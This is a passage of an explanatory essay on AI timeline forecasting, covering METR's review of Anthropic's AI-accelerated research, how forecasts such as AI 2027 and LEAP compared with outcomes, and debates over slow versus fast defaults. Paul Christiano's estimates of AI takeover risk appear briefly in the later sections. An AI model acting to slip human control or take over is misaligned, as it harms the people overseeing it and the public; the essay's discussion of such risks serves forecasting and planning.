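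In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended withholding details, saying they are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. The motive is reasonable, but the public is left relying on METR's judgement.

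Some evidence suggests that METR's judgement was independent. Anthropic had said in an August report on the risks of automating its research that its models had not crossed its early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR also concluded that the public version of Anthropic's report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported.

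### From twice as fast to 2027

Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's figures that AI itself has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. The number follows if progress is twice as fast, AI accounts for 80% of the change, and the causes multiply:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

The remaining causes then contribute 2^0.2, or about 1.15. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 for the ends of METR's range, and 1.3 for the figure that includes all developers.

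The team then looked for the point in *AI 2027* at which AI speeds up progress by the same amount. That point comes about five months after November 2026, so they describe Anthropic as five months ahead of the scenario. The comparison covers only this quantity. In August, they scored the scenario's predictions more broadly and found that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of its pace.

A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress also requires a larger speed-up in algorithmic progress, because some overall progress comes from buying more chips, which AI researchers do little to speed up. If better algorithms normally supply half of the progress, they would have to improve 2.4 times as fast to make the total 1.7 times as fast, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7. Research also needs computing power, so the staff's productivity would have to rise more than 2.4-fold.

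The result surprised the team's own model. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The team therefore tried several ways of estimating when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
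| Extend the staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing boost to research from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates agree quite well, but all of the methods depend heavily on recent data from Anthropic, so an error in those data would move several dates at once. The February date is also weaker because it comes from a small, unusual group of simulations. The result was very unlikely under the model that produced them, which is also a reason to distrust the model. The date became later when the team also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

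The fourth method addresses the same question as Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9%. Forecasters agree that each gain in capability now helps research more than it used to. Those who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assume that this boost will keep growing, but a bottleneck in computing power or judgement could stop that growth.

### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI's success rates, described earlier, provide a check from a second company. They rose rapidly, but even in October OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. The agents completed only 35% of tasks that involved launching training runs, a far lower share than for monitoring them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that they completed 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks, but still had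 trouble with research judgement and planning experiments.

That is roughly what the mechanism predicts for an early stage, when execution is ahead of judgement. Agents were still rarely used for high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI had already announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

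OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the first answer means that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, because 60% of the staff with agents would do as much as the full staff without them. The estimate for Anthropic is also about 1.7, but OpenAI's figure measures people's productivity, so the effect on its overall progress would be smaller. Three months may also be too short for a team to feel the loss of colleagues who choose its research directions.

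### 2027 as a possibility or a baseline

Zvi Mowshowitz thought people should have shortened their forecasts months before METR's report. Yet he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, even if nobody had tried to slow AI down. Small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can change the date a lot, as the three inputs to the uplift calculation show.

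Mowshowitz's warning against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline therefore applies even to people who accept METR's findings. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, which leaves at least a 35% chance that it will take longer. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a well-supported fast case, provided that the planner states the milestone and the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Treating it as the central expectation requires more confidence that Anthropic's acceleration will continue, and one year of mostly redacted evidence is not enough to justify that confidence.

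## Comparing the forecasts with what happened

Over the 18 months to October 2026, most forecasters underestimated AI, especially in mathematics, programming and revenue. Forecasts for 2025 alone were more balanced. The best-known fast scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd compared the forecasts of four groups in October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. When a leader said something would happen in six months, it would have been fairly safe to assume six to 18 months.

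Todd's forecasts were among the more optimistic. In August 2025 Todd joined LEAP, the expert panel described earlier, and predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert on the panel had expected 75% by 2030 and the median member of the public 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a central forecast of 90% or more for 2030.

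The experts also underestimated AI's progress on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025 their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. One reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so solving a few more can look like years of progress. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, two more than the earlier models combined.

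Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* forecast only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may turn out too high. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

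Todd gives two reasons for the misses. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody knew whether the new trend would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also underestimated how quickly a low score can grow. When models improve steadily, their score on a hard benchmark tends to double at regular intervals until it nears the middle of the scale. A score that has risen from 2% to 4% is therefore likely to reach 8%, 16% and 32% over the next three intervals, while a forecaster who adds two points each time would expect 6%, 8% and 10%.

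How accurate company leaders seem depends on whose statements one counts. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Elon Musk as saying that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and would come the next year "for sure". Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, thought AI would probably do any job at a screen better and more cheaply than a person "by next year". By early December 2026, neither had happened. Leaders who are raising money have a reason to promise early dates, so their good record in this period may not last.

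### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the publication AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of all 421 respondents. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The respondents therefore expected faster AI progress than almost any other group.

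| Measure | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too fast |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
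| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |

Some respondents forecast Cybench scores incorrectly because they expected companies to withhold high scores, which suggest that a model could help attackers. On revenue, the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew 4.8-fold, so a forecast that started from $6.4 billion and assumed revenue would triple would still have been too low, at $19.2 billion.

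These respondents forecast FrontierMath much better than LEAP's members did. They gave 40% for the end of 2025, while Todd, months later, gave 32% for the end of 2026. But within the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no better at predicting the next 12 months than those who expected them later.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* made many predictions tied to specific dates. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which divided the actual pace of change in each quantity by the pace in the scenario, so 100% means on schedule. It found that events overall had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

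That figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. To keep those seven from dominating the result, the authors averaged within each category first and then across categories. A plain average of all 15 predictions is 75%, and the median is 84%.

Software benchmarks were far behind schedule. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Time horizon grew about as fast as in a typical run of the model behind the scenario (1.04 times the pace), but about a third slower than in the published graph, which contained an error (0.66 times the pace).

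The grade for AI's help with research shows another difficulty. After *AI 2027* came out, a METR trial found that open-source developers took longer to complete tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The forecasters therefore lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start of 2025. Their new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their old one for the start, so comparing the two showed almost no progress. The AI Futures Project conceded in reply to a reader that this arguably made the grade too harsh.

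*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% by August 2026. Part of the rise may come from the authors dropping their mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the list, including the one for SWE-bench. Their largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which they had expected to grow much faster. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign of that.

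A scenario can be roughly right about pace but wrong about politics or industry structure. *Situational Awareness*, an essay from 2024, predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) checked the essay's main predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade.

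### LEAP as a test in progress

In spring 2026, LEAP asked its members to forecast the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any AI model would have by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result exceeded the public's median forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

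The experts' median forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months. That matches METR's long-run rate, but the recent trend at the time was much faster. Todd had forecast six hours and in October still thought that was on track. The final figure may be hard to settle, since METR has warned that its tasks can no longer measure the strongest models accurately.

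The panel also estimated when a model would reach eight hours at 80% success. The experts' median was 2030, the superforecasters' 2028 and the public's 2037. Eight hours is 2.4 doublings from 1.5 hours, so at one doubling every seven months a model would reach it around September 2027. The experts' date would require the doubling time to lengthen to nearly two years. Medians of separate questions don't have to fit together exactly, but this gap is wide enough to make autumn 2027 a useful checkpoint.

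Superforecasters have changed their minds more than experts have. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, members twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. In the first surveys, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts, but they now expect progress on eight-hour tasks two years sooner.

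### Mathematics in autumn 2026

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one of them. That summer LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve another or assist substantially in solving one. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

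Other forecasts were later still. Todd reports that more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a similar question in December 2024, and their median date was about 2054. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a handful of people answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which asks when AI will solve one without human help and get the proof into a peer-reviewed journal. Their median went from December 2033 in January 2025 to December 2035 in June 2026.

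Three months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. It was the second of the six remaining problems to be solved that autumn. thezvi writes in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof of the hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

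LEAP will still record "no" for 2027 because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, as Dan Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. It can't accept the solution before late 2028, and it took seven years to accept the only earlier one. A similar delay now would make the answer for 2030 "no" as well. Mayland had read the rules and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The panel's low numbers for the early dates are therefore partly forecasts of how slowly the institute works, and a forecaster who thought AI could never do such mathematics will get an excellent score for 2027.

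The panelists' written reasons are easier to judge. One specialist who gave a low probability wrote that current AI seemed unable to do this kind of creative mathematics "at all". Another cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Many of those who gave high probabilities relied on Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he had said that DeepMind and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. Reporters later identified it as Navier–Stokes. The solution came from OpenAI instead, 20 months after his statement and two months later than the latest date he gave.

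The experts gave the event a 60% chance of happening by 2040, and it happened. They didn't foresee how early it could come, but none of this shows that 60% was a bad estimate.

### What a track record can show

A forecasting record is strong evidence of bias only if it contains many independent questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes research on about a million settled questions, enough to find that forecasts generally matched events but were biased in some highly consequential areas. Todd made five formal forecasts for LEAP. Three results fell within Todd's stated ranges, and the other two forecasts were too slow. If misses were equally likely in either direction, both would be too slow a quarter of the time.

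The larger record has more questions, but many of them depend on the same cause. Better training on problems with checkable answers raises scores on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench and METR's tasks together, and probably helped with the Millennium problems too. If every pair among n questions has a correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. The misses of 2025 and 2026 may therefore amount to one large surprise about checkable tasks, which many forecasters failed to foresee.

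The choice of questions also affects how forecasts compare with what happened. Ajeya Cotra of METR made ten predictions in January 2026 and scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI was well ahead of the predictions in mathematics, with perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it had finished a Pokémon game. It was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests, and Cotra could not tell whether it could manage a child's birthday party. Overall, AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. But Cotra had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are the easiest for AI.

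Experts may turn out to have overestimated how fast AI will progress in the physical world. LEAP's median expert expects driverless cars to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027. Mayland expects 2.2%, because companies have to deal with regulators city by city.

A forecaster can also underestimate AI's progress on tests while overestimating its progress on real work. Naam compares *AI 2027* and extensions of METR's trend with OpenAI's records of what its agents do inside the company. From June to October 2026, the length of the real tasks that these agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than either forecast had implied. However, customers paid more for AI than even the optimists had expected. A planner who cares about jobs should therefore give little weight to the forecasting error on FrontierMath and more to forecasts of adoption and spending, though far fewer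 of those have been resolved.

Bias is also different from overconfidence. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right, whatever happened. Widening the ranges would have solved this, but moving them all towards faster progress would not.

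Past bias in forecasts also doesn't reliably predict future bias. Someone who read the grading of *AI 2027* in February 2026 could reasonably have concluded that fast forecasters should add a year or two to their dates, but progress then sped up. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to make AI research only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026. Lifland and colleagues later put the figure for Anthropic at 1.7. Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd had corrected both of the mistakes described above by the end of 2025, and did better afterwards. Lifland and colleagues have already moved their dates earlier because of the acceleration, so a planner who moves them earlier again because forecasts have been too slow would be counting the same evidence twice.

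## Arguing for a slow or a fast default

People who favour a slow or a fast default have to argue for it, because past forecasting errors do not settle what a planner should assume next. Some of their disagreements are about facts, such as whether AI can take over AI research. Others arise because one side is talking about capability and the other about adoption, or because each side expects the other to prove its case. In 2026, several of the people who made the best-known arguments changed their predicted dates.

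### New technologies take decades to spread

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known case for a slow default. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, 12 days after *AI 2027* appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word does not mean unimportant. They argue that a general-purpose technology changes the economy only as people find uses for it and organisations rearrange their work around it, which took decades with earlier technologies. They expect AI's large effects to take decades too, because it has to go through the same steps.

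This is a forecast of adoption, and it does not predict when AI will gain any particular ability. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned that people who had moved towards their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might not have understood it. By the same reasoning, an impressive model does not refute their view, but a sudden change in the economy soon after AI reached some level of ability would. In one of the essays collected in *At a glance*, they deny that there is any threshold of ability that would cause such a change.

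Software is a good place to test the argument, because programmers already work on computers and take up new tools quickly. In a note on Anthropic's figures for automated research, Narayanan writes that AI now produces nearly all the code at many companies. Teams release software moderately faster, without the explosion in output or the obsolescence of engineers that people had hoped for or feared a year earlier. It is unclear whether users are better off. If AI is this slow to bring benefits in software, it is unlikely to be faster in hospitals or courts.

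Those who argue for a fast default reply that the most important user of AI may be the company that built it. An AI company can use a new model for its own research the day training ends, without waiting for customers to adopt it. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method used to train ChatGPT on human feedback, goes further. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that even a system trained entirely inside a data center could become too capable for people to compete with or control. That could happen while offices were still deciding how to use the previous year's chatbot.

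The history of electricity is good evidence about when AI will change most workplaces, but weak evidence about how capable the best AI will become in the meantime. A labour ministry can therefore reasonably start from Narayanan and Kapoor's slow default, but a security agency can't, because the danger it deals with may not depend on how widely AI is adopted.

### AI cannot learn on the job

Patel (2025) based his case for slower progress on the limited capabilities of language models. He argued that employees are useful mainly because they pick up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. Language models do not learn this way, and he saw no obvious way to make them do so. He therefore did not expect AI to transform the economy within the next few years. He thought that if progress stopped completely, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear.

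Patel based his argument partly on the more than 100 hours he had spent building AI tools for his podcast. He rated the models five out of ten at simple jobs such as tidying a transcript. A model might learn his preferences during a session, but it lost them when the session ended. He compared using written instructions to teaching the saxophone by dismissing each student at the first mistake and giving the next one notes on what went wrong.

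Patel said he would take an even bet on 2028 for AI that could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices. He would take the same bet on 2032 for AI that learned any white-collar job as easily as a person.

Two forecasters replied below the essay. Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of human-like learning by the end of 2028. He expected AI to speed up AI research before then, so an advance that seemed likely in 2032 would arrive years early. Ryan Greenblatt thought that human and AI learning differed in degree. In his view, people learn at work by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. AI was worse at judging its own results and needed more examples, but it was improving at both. Greenblatt also doubted that learning was the main obstacle in most jobs, and guessed that AI would fully automate AI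 research before it learned from experience as efficiently as the best people.

Patel held to his view in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying a supply chain of firms to build practice environments where models learned to use a web browser or a spreadsheet. He reasoned that this approach was doomed if the companies were close to an AI that could learn like a person.

By November 2026 Patel had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he recalls that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and considers 2027 plausible. He was persuaded by AI's results in mathematics, the published data on how Anthropic and OpenAI use AI in their research, and several months of debating the question.

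Patel no longer assumes that AI must be able to learn on the job before it can transform anything. AI had not gained this ability when he changed his mind, and he still thinks it is worse than people at almost everything. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he complains that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. But he now believes AI can automate AI research without learning on the job, and that automated research will then supply the missing ability. Someone who quotes the 2025 essay as evidence for a slow default therefore has to explain why AI research, in particular, requires that ability.

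### Full automation needs many separate advances

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, is often cited as the leading expert with a long timeline. He argues that remote work as a whole draws on many abilities, that AI still lacks several of them, and that each will take a separate advance. Full automation of remote work would therefore have to wait for the last of these advances. In 2025, his median estimate for when that would happen was 2045.

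Whether the argument holds depends on how far the advances share a cause. Suppose full automation needs six more of them, and each has a 70% chance of arriving by 2035. If they are independent, the chance of having all six by then is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that automated AI research delivers all six together, and that otherwise each has a 40% chance. Each advance still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of having all six is

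0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4⁶

or just over 50%. A long list of missing abilities is thus strong evidence for a late date only if no single development could supply them all.

Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed this in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), recorded for his podcast in late November. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gave 2040 as his median for full automation. That is five years earlier than the median he gave in 2025, and the shift is larger if he now includes physical work. He said he and Kokotajlo differ mainly on the likelihood of a "software-only singularity", in which AI makes ever better use of a fixed amount of computing power and data. The feedback would last long enough to produce perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years because he thinks the evidence is too weak for a higher figure. Kokotajlo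 gives it more than 50%, and expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly once AI research is automated.

A forecast with a median of 2040 can still include a chance of up to one in five that AI surpasses every human expert before 2029. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely, and that society needs a workable plan on either view. Anyone who cites Erdil's median as a reason not to prepare for the next three years is leaving out the chance he gives to this early outcome.

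### AI already speeds up AI research

The main argument for a fast default has the following steps:

1. AI is now very good at problems whose answers a computer can check.
2. Much of AI research consists of such problems.
3. AI will therefore soon do much of that research, and better AI will do it faster still.

Patel treats AI's progress in mathematics as a preview of its progress in AI research. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved the prize problem without being able to do either. He adds that mathematicians want to understand their subject, while AI companies mainly want methods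 that work, so solving one narrow problem after another would be worth more in AI research than in mathematics. He also cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

A reader named Cindy Wu objected that AI research isn't so easy to check, because somebody first has to turn a vague goal into a measure that a model can't cheat on, and that this is most of the work. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as pretraining loss or the time an AI takes to master a video game it has never seen. He had also paid for a study, with the Princeton student Jerry Han, of why pretraining improved between 2019 and 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement than better model designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial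 examples, which takes expertise only in machine learning.

The study answers part of Wu's objection, but pretraining loss is an incomplete measure of capability. The reasoning model o1 was much more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, so an automated researcher that optimized only for lower loss would have had no reason to develop it. Ideas are also harder to check than in mathematics, where a computer can verify a finished proof with little computation. Testing an idea for training a frontier model may require an experiment at frontier scale.

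Narayanan disputes the last step of the argument. He argues that handing a task to AI is different from automating the whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but none of it was yet at the highest level of automation. Narayanan expects AI to take over any task that people can specify, leaving people with the work between tasks that nobody knows how to write down, so people would still set the pace. He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

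That warning applies to some of the fast side's favourite figures. According to Patel, the heaviest-spending tenth of OpenAI's researchers used around $1,000 of AI a day at the start of the summer and more than $7,000 by the end of August. These figures don't measure what the researchers discovered. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is better evidence because it is based on results. But it covers only well-specified tasks, which are the ones Narayanan expects AI to take over.

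The size of the effect is also in dispute. Naam calculated in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures, 9% against a required 15%, imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. The two calculations may not define strength in the same way, but a gap that large shows that the strength of the feedback is still very uncertain. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. Patel expects AI to fit about six years of progress, equivalent to that between GPT-3 and GPT-6, into a single year, which would also require much more than METR found.

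### What Christiano said in November

Christiano's recent statements support a fast default, but they are easy to confuse because they answer different questions. In his interview with Patel, he put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about one in three if AI companies do not slow down. By superintelligence he meant AI much better than people at almost everything. He put the risk that AI takes over within that year closer to 10% than to 1%. In lectures in Toronto, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he called the risk of a takeover within three years "high". He compared that risk to a coin flip if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, but he hoped it would be much lower because they will not do that.

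Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that AI's performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science, along with METR's findings at Anthropic, had shifted Christiano's views in the preceding two months. Christiano also said that AI had been moving much faster than he anticipated a year earlier. He thinks the doubled pace already includes the effects of diminishing returns and limited computing power. This is a good answer to the claim that such bottlenecks must already be holding progress back, but it does not rule out a bottleneck that becomes serious later.

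Christiano told the audience that there is no quantitative model of a takeover, that no set of similar past events can supply a rate, and that any number is someone's subjective opinion. His judgement deserves weight because he has worked on these questions for over a decade and has led AI safety work for the American government. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. Still, a planner should treat one in three as an expert's considered opinion, with a wide margin of error in both directions.

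The November forecasts are also less independent than they seem. The AI Futures Project, Patel and Christiano all announced earlier dates within two weeks of METR's report and relied on it. Thomas Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, also worked with Patel on his essay. If METR overestimated how much AI is contributing at Anthropic, all three forecasts are too early for the same reason.

### The money behind the forecasts

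One argument for a fast default is that companies have already borrowed and signed contracts to buy enormous amounts of computing power. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #192*, for example, that Anthropic arranged $63 billion of debt for Google's AI chips in the autumn of 2026. More computing power has reliably produced more capable AI, so progress should continue for years regardless of what anyone now thinks of the technology.

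The money already committed to AI is a good reason not to expect progress to stop abruptly in 2027. But that money guarantees only a certain amount of computing power, and past progress came from rapid growth in computing power. According to Patel in 2025, the computing power used to train the best models has grown more than fourfold a year. At fourfold a year, a training run four years from now would use 256 times as much as one today. Patel argued that shortages of chips and power, and eventually the size of the economy, would end this growth by about 2030. If AI had not transformed the world by then, its chance of doing so in any given year would fall sharply. So the investment argument supports expecting fast progress this decade and slower progress in the next. The exception is a software-only singularity, which by definition needs no extra chips.

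Sceptics instead see the money as a reason to discount what company leaders say, since those who forecast powerful AI soon find it easier to raise funds and recruit staff. Forethought records that Dario Amodei, for instance, said in February 2025 that such AI would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, while forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 were spreading. Mowshowitz observed that the company's message to investors differed from what it said elsewhere.

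The discount is fair, but it has limits. If a leader would have predicted AI by 2027 whatever he believed, his prediction is not evidence for that date or for a later one. Anthropic's filing for its share sale is also harder to dismiss as promotion, because a company can be sued over false statements in such a document. According to Hyperdimensional, the filing warned that the company might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. But lawyers tend to list every conceivable risk in these filings, because investors can hardly sue over a danger they were told about.

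Many people with short timelines have no commercial interest in promoting them, and some sceptics have interests of their own. Erdil works for one of the leading AI companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding their thesis into a book due in 2027. These interests don't make their arguments wrong. It is more useful to check how a forecaster's predictions with specific dates have turned out, and by that test company leaders have recently been only slightly too optimistic.

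### Who has to prove what

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same data. People who favour a slow default often say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They argue that no technology has ever taken over its own development and surpassed its makers within a few years, so anyone who predicts this has to prove it. Until then, they think planners should assume that AI will develop like other technologies. Narayanan makes this argument when he calls the experience of software engineering the "default expectation" for AI research.

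Advocates of a fast default argue the reverse. AI has improved exponentially for years on almost every measure, so anyone who expects it to slow down is predicting a change and has to produce the evidence.

The arguments for a slow and a fast default both depend on what AI is compared with. Someone who compares it with electricity will find superintelligence by 2030 an extraordinary claim, while someone who looks at AI's own record since 2019 will say the same of a sudden slowdown. That record is also a less neutral baseline than it may seem, because someone has to choose which years to measure.

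The choice of tasks makes an even larger difference. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person years or decades, if the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. At 90% success, the prediction was only hours or days. Naam's figure for everyday work inside OpenAI was 16 minutes at 80% success. A working year is about 7,500 times as long as 16 minutes, so "the trend" could have very different starting points.

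Naam's comparison with METR's scale is closer, because it keeps the success rate at 80%. Estimates on that scale are 33 times as long as the real tasks at OpenAI. METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold, since its task times come from generally skilled programmers and a specialist would be faster. Naam finds that the gap has been growing, so a planner can't assume a fixed delay. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, or five doublings, and test results doubled every four months, real work would trail them by 20 months, a delay that would hardly matter for a plan that runs to 2030.

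A short calculation shows how much the burden of proof can matter. Suppose one planner gives self-sustaining acceleration a 1% chance and another gives it 20%. Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if the acceleration is coming as it would be otherwise. The first planner should move to about 9% and the second to about 71%. They agree about the evidence, but the first still calls the fast case unproven while the second calls it likely. Arguing about METR's data will not resolve their disagreement until they compare their starting estimates.

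In a court, the burden of proof decides who wins when the evidence is inconclusive. The prosecution bears it because convicting an innocent person is considered worse than letting a guilty one go. That judgement doesn't make the defendant any more likely to be innocent. Similarly, a planner may demand strong evidence before taking an expensive and irreversible step, and much weaker evidence before taking a cheap precaution. The planner's estimate of how likely fast progress is should be the same in both cases. Ord rejects both defaults in favour of a broad spread of dates.

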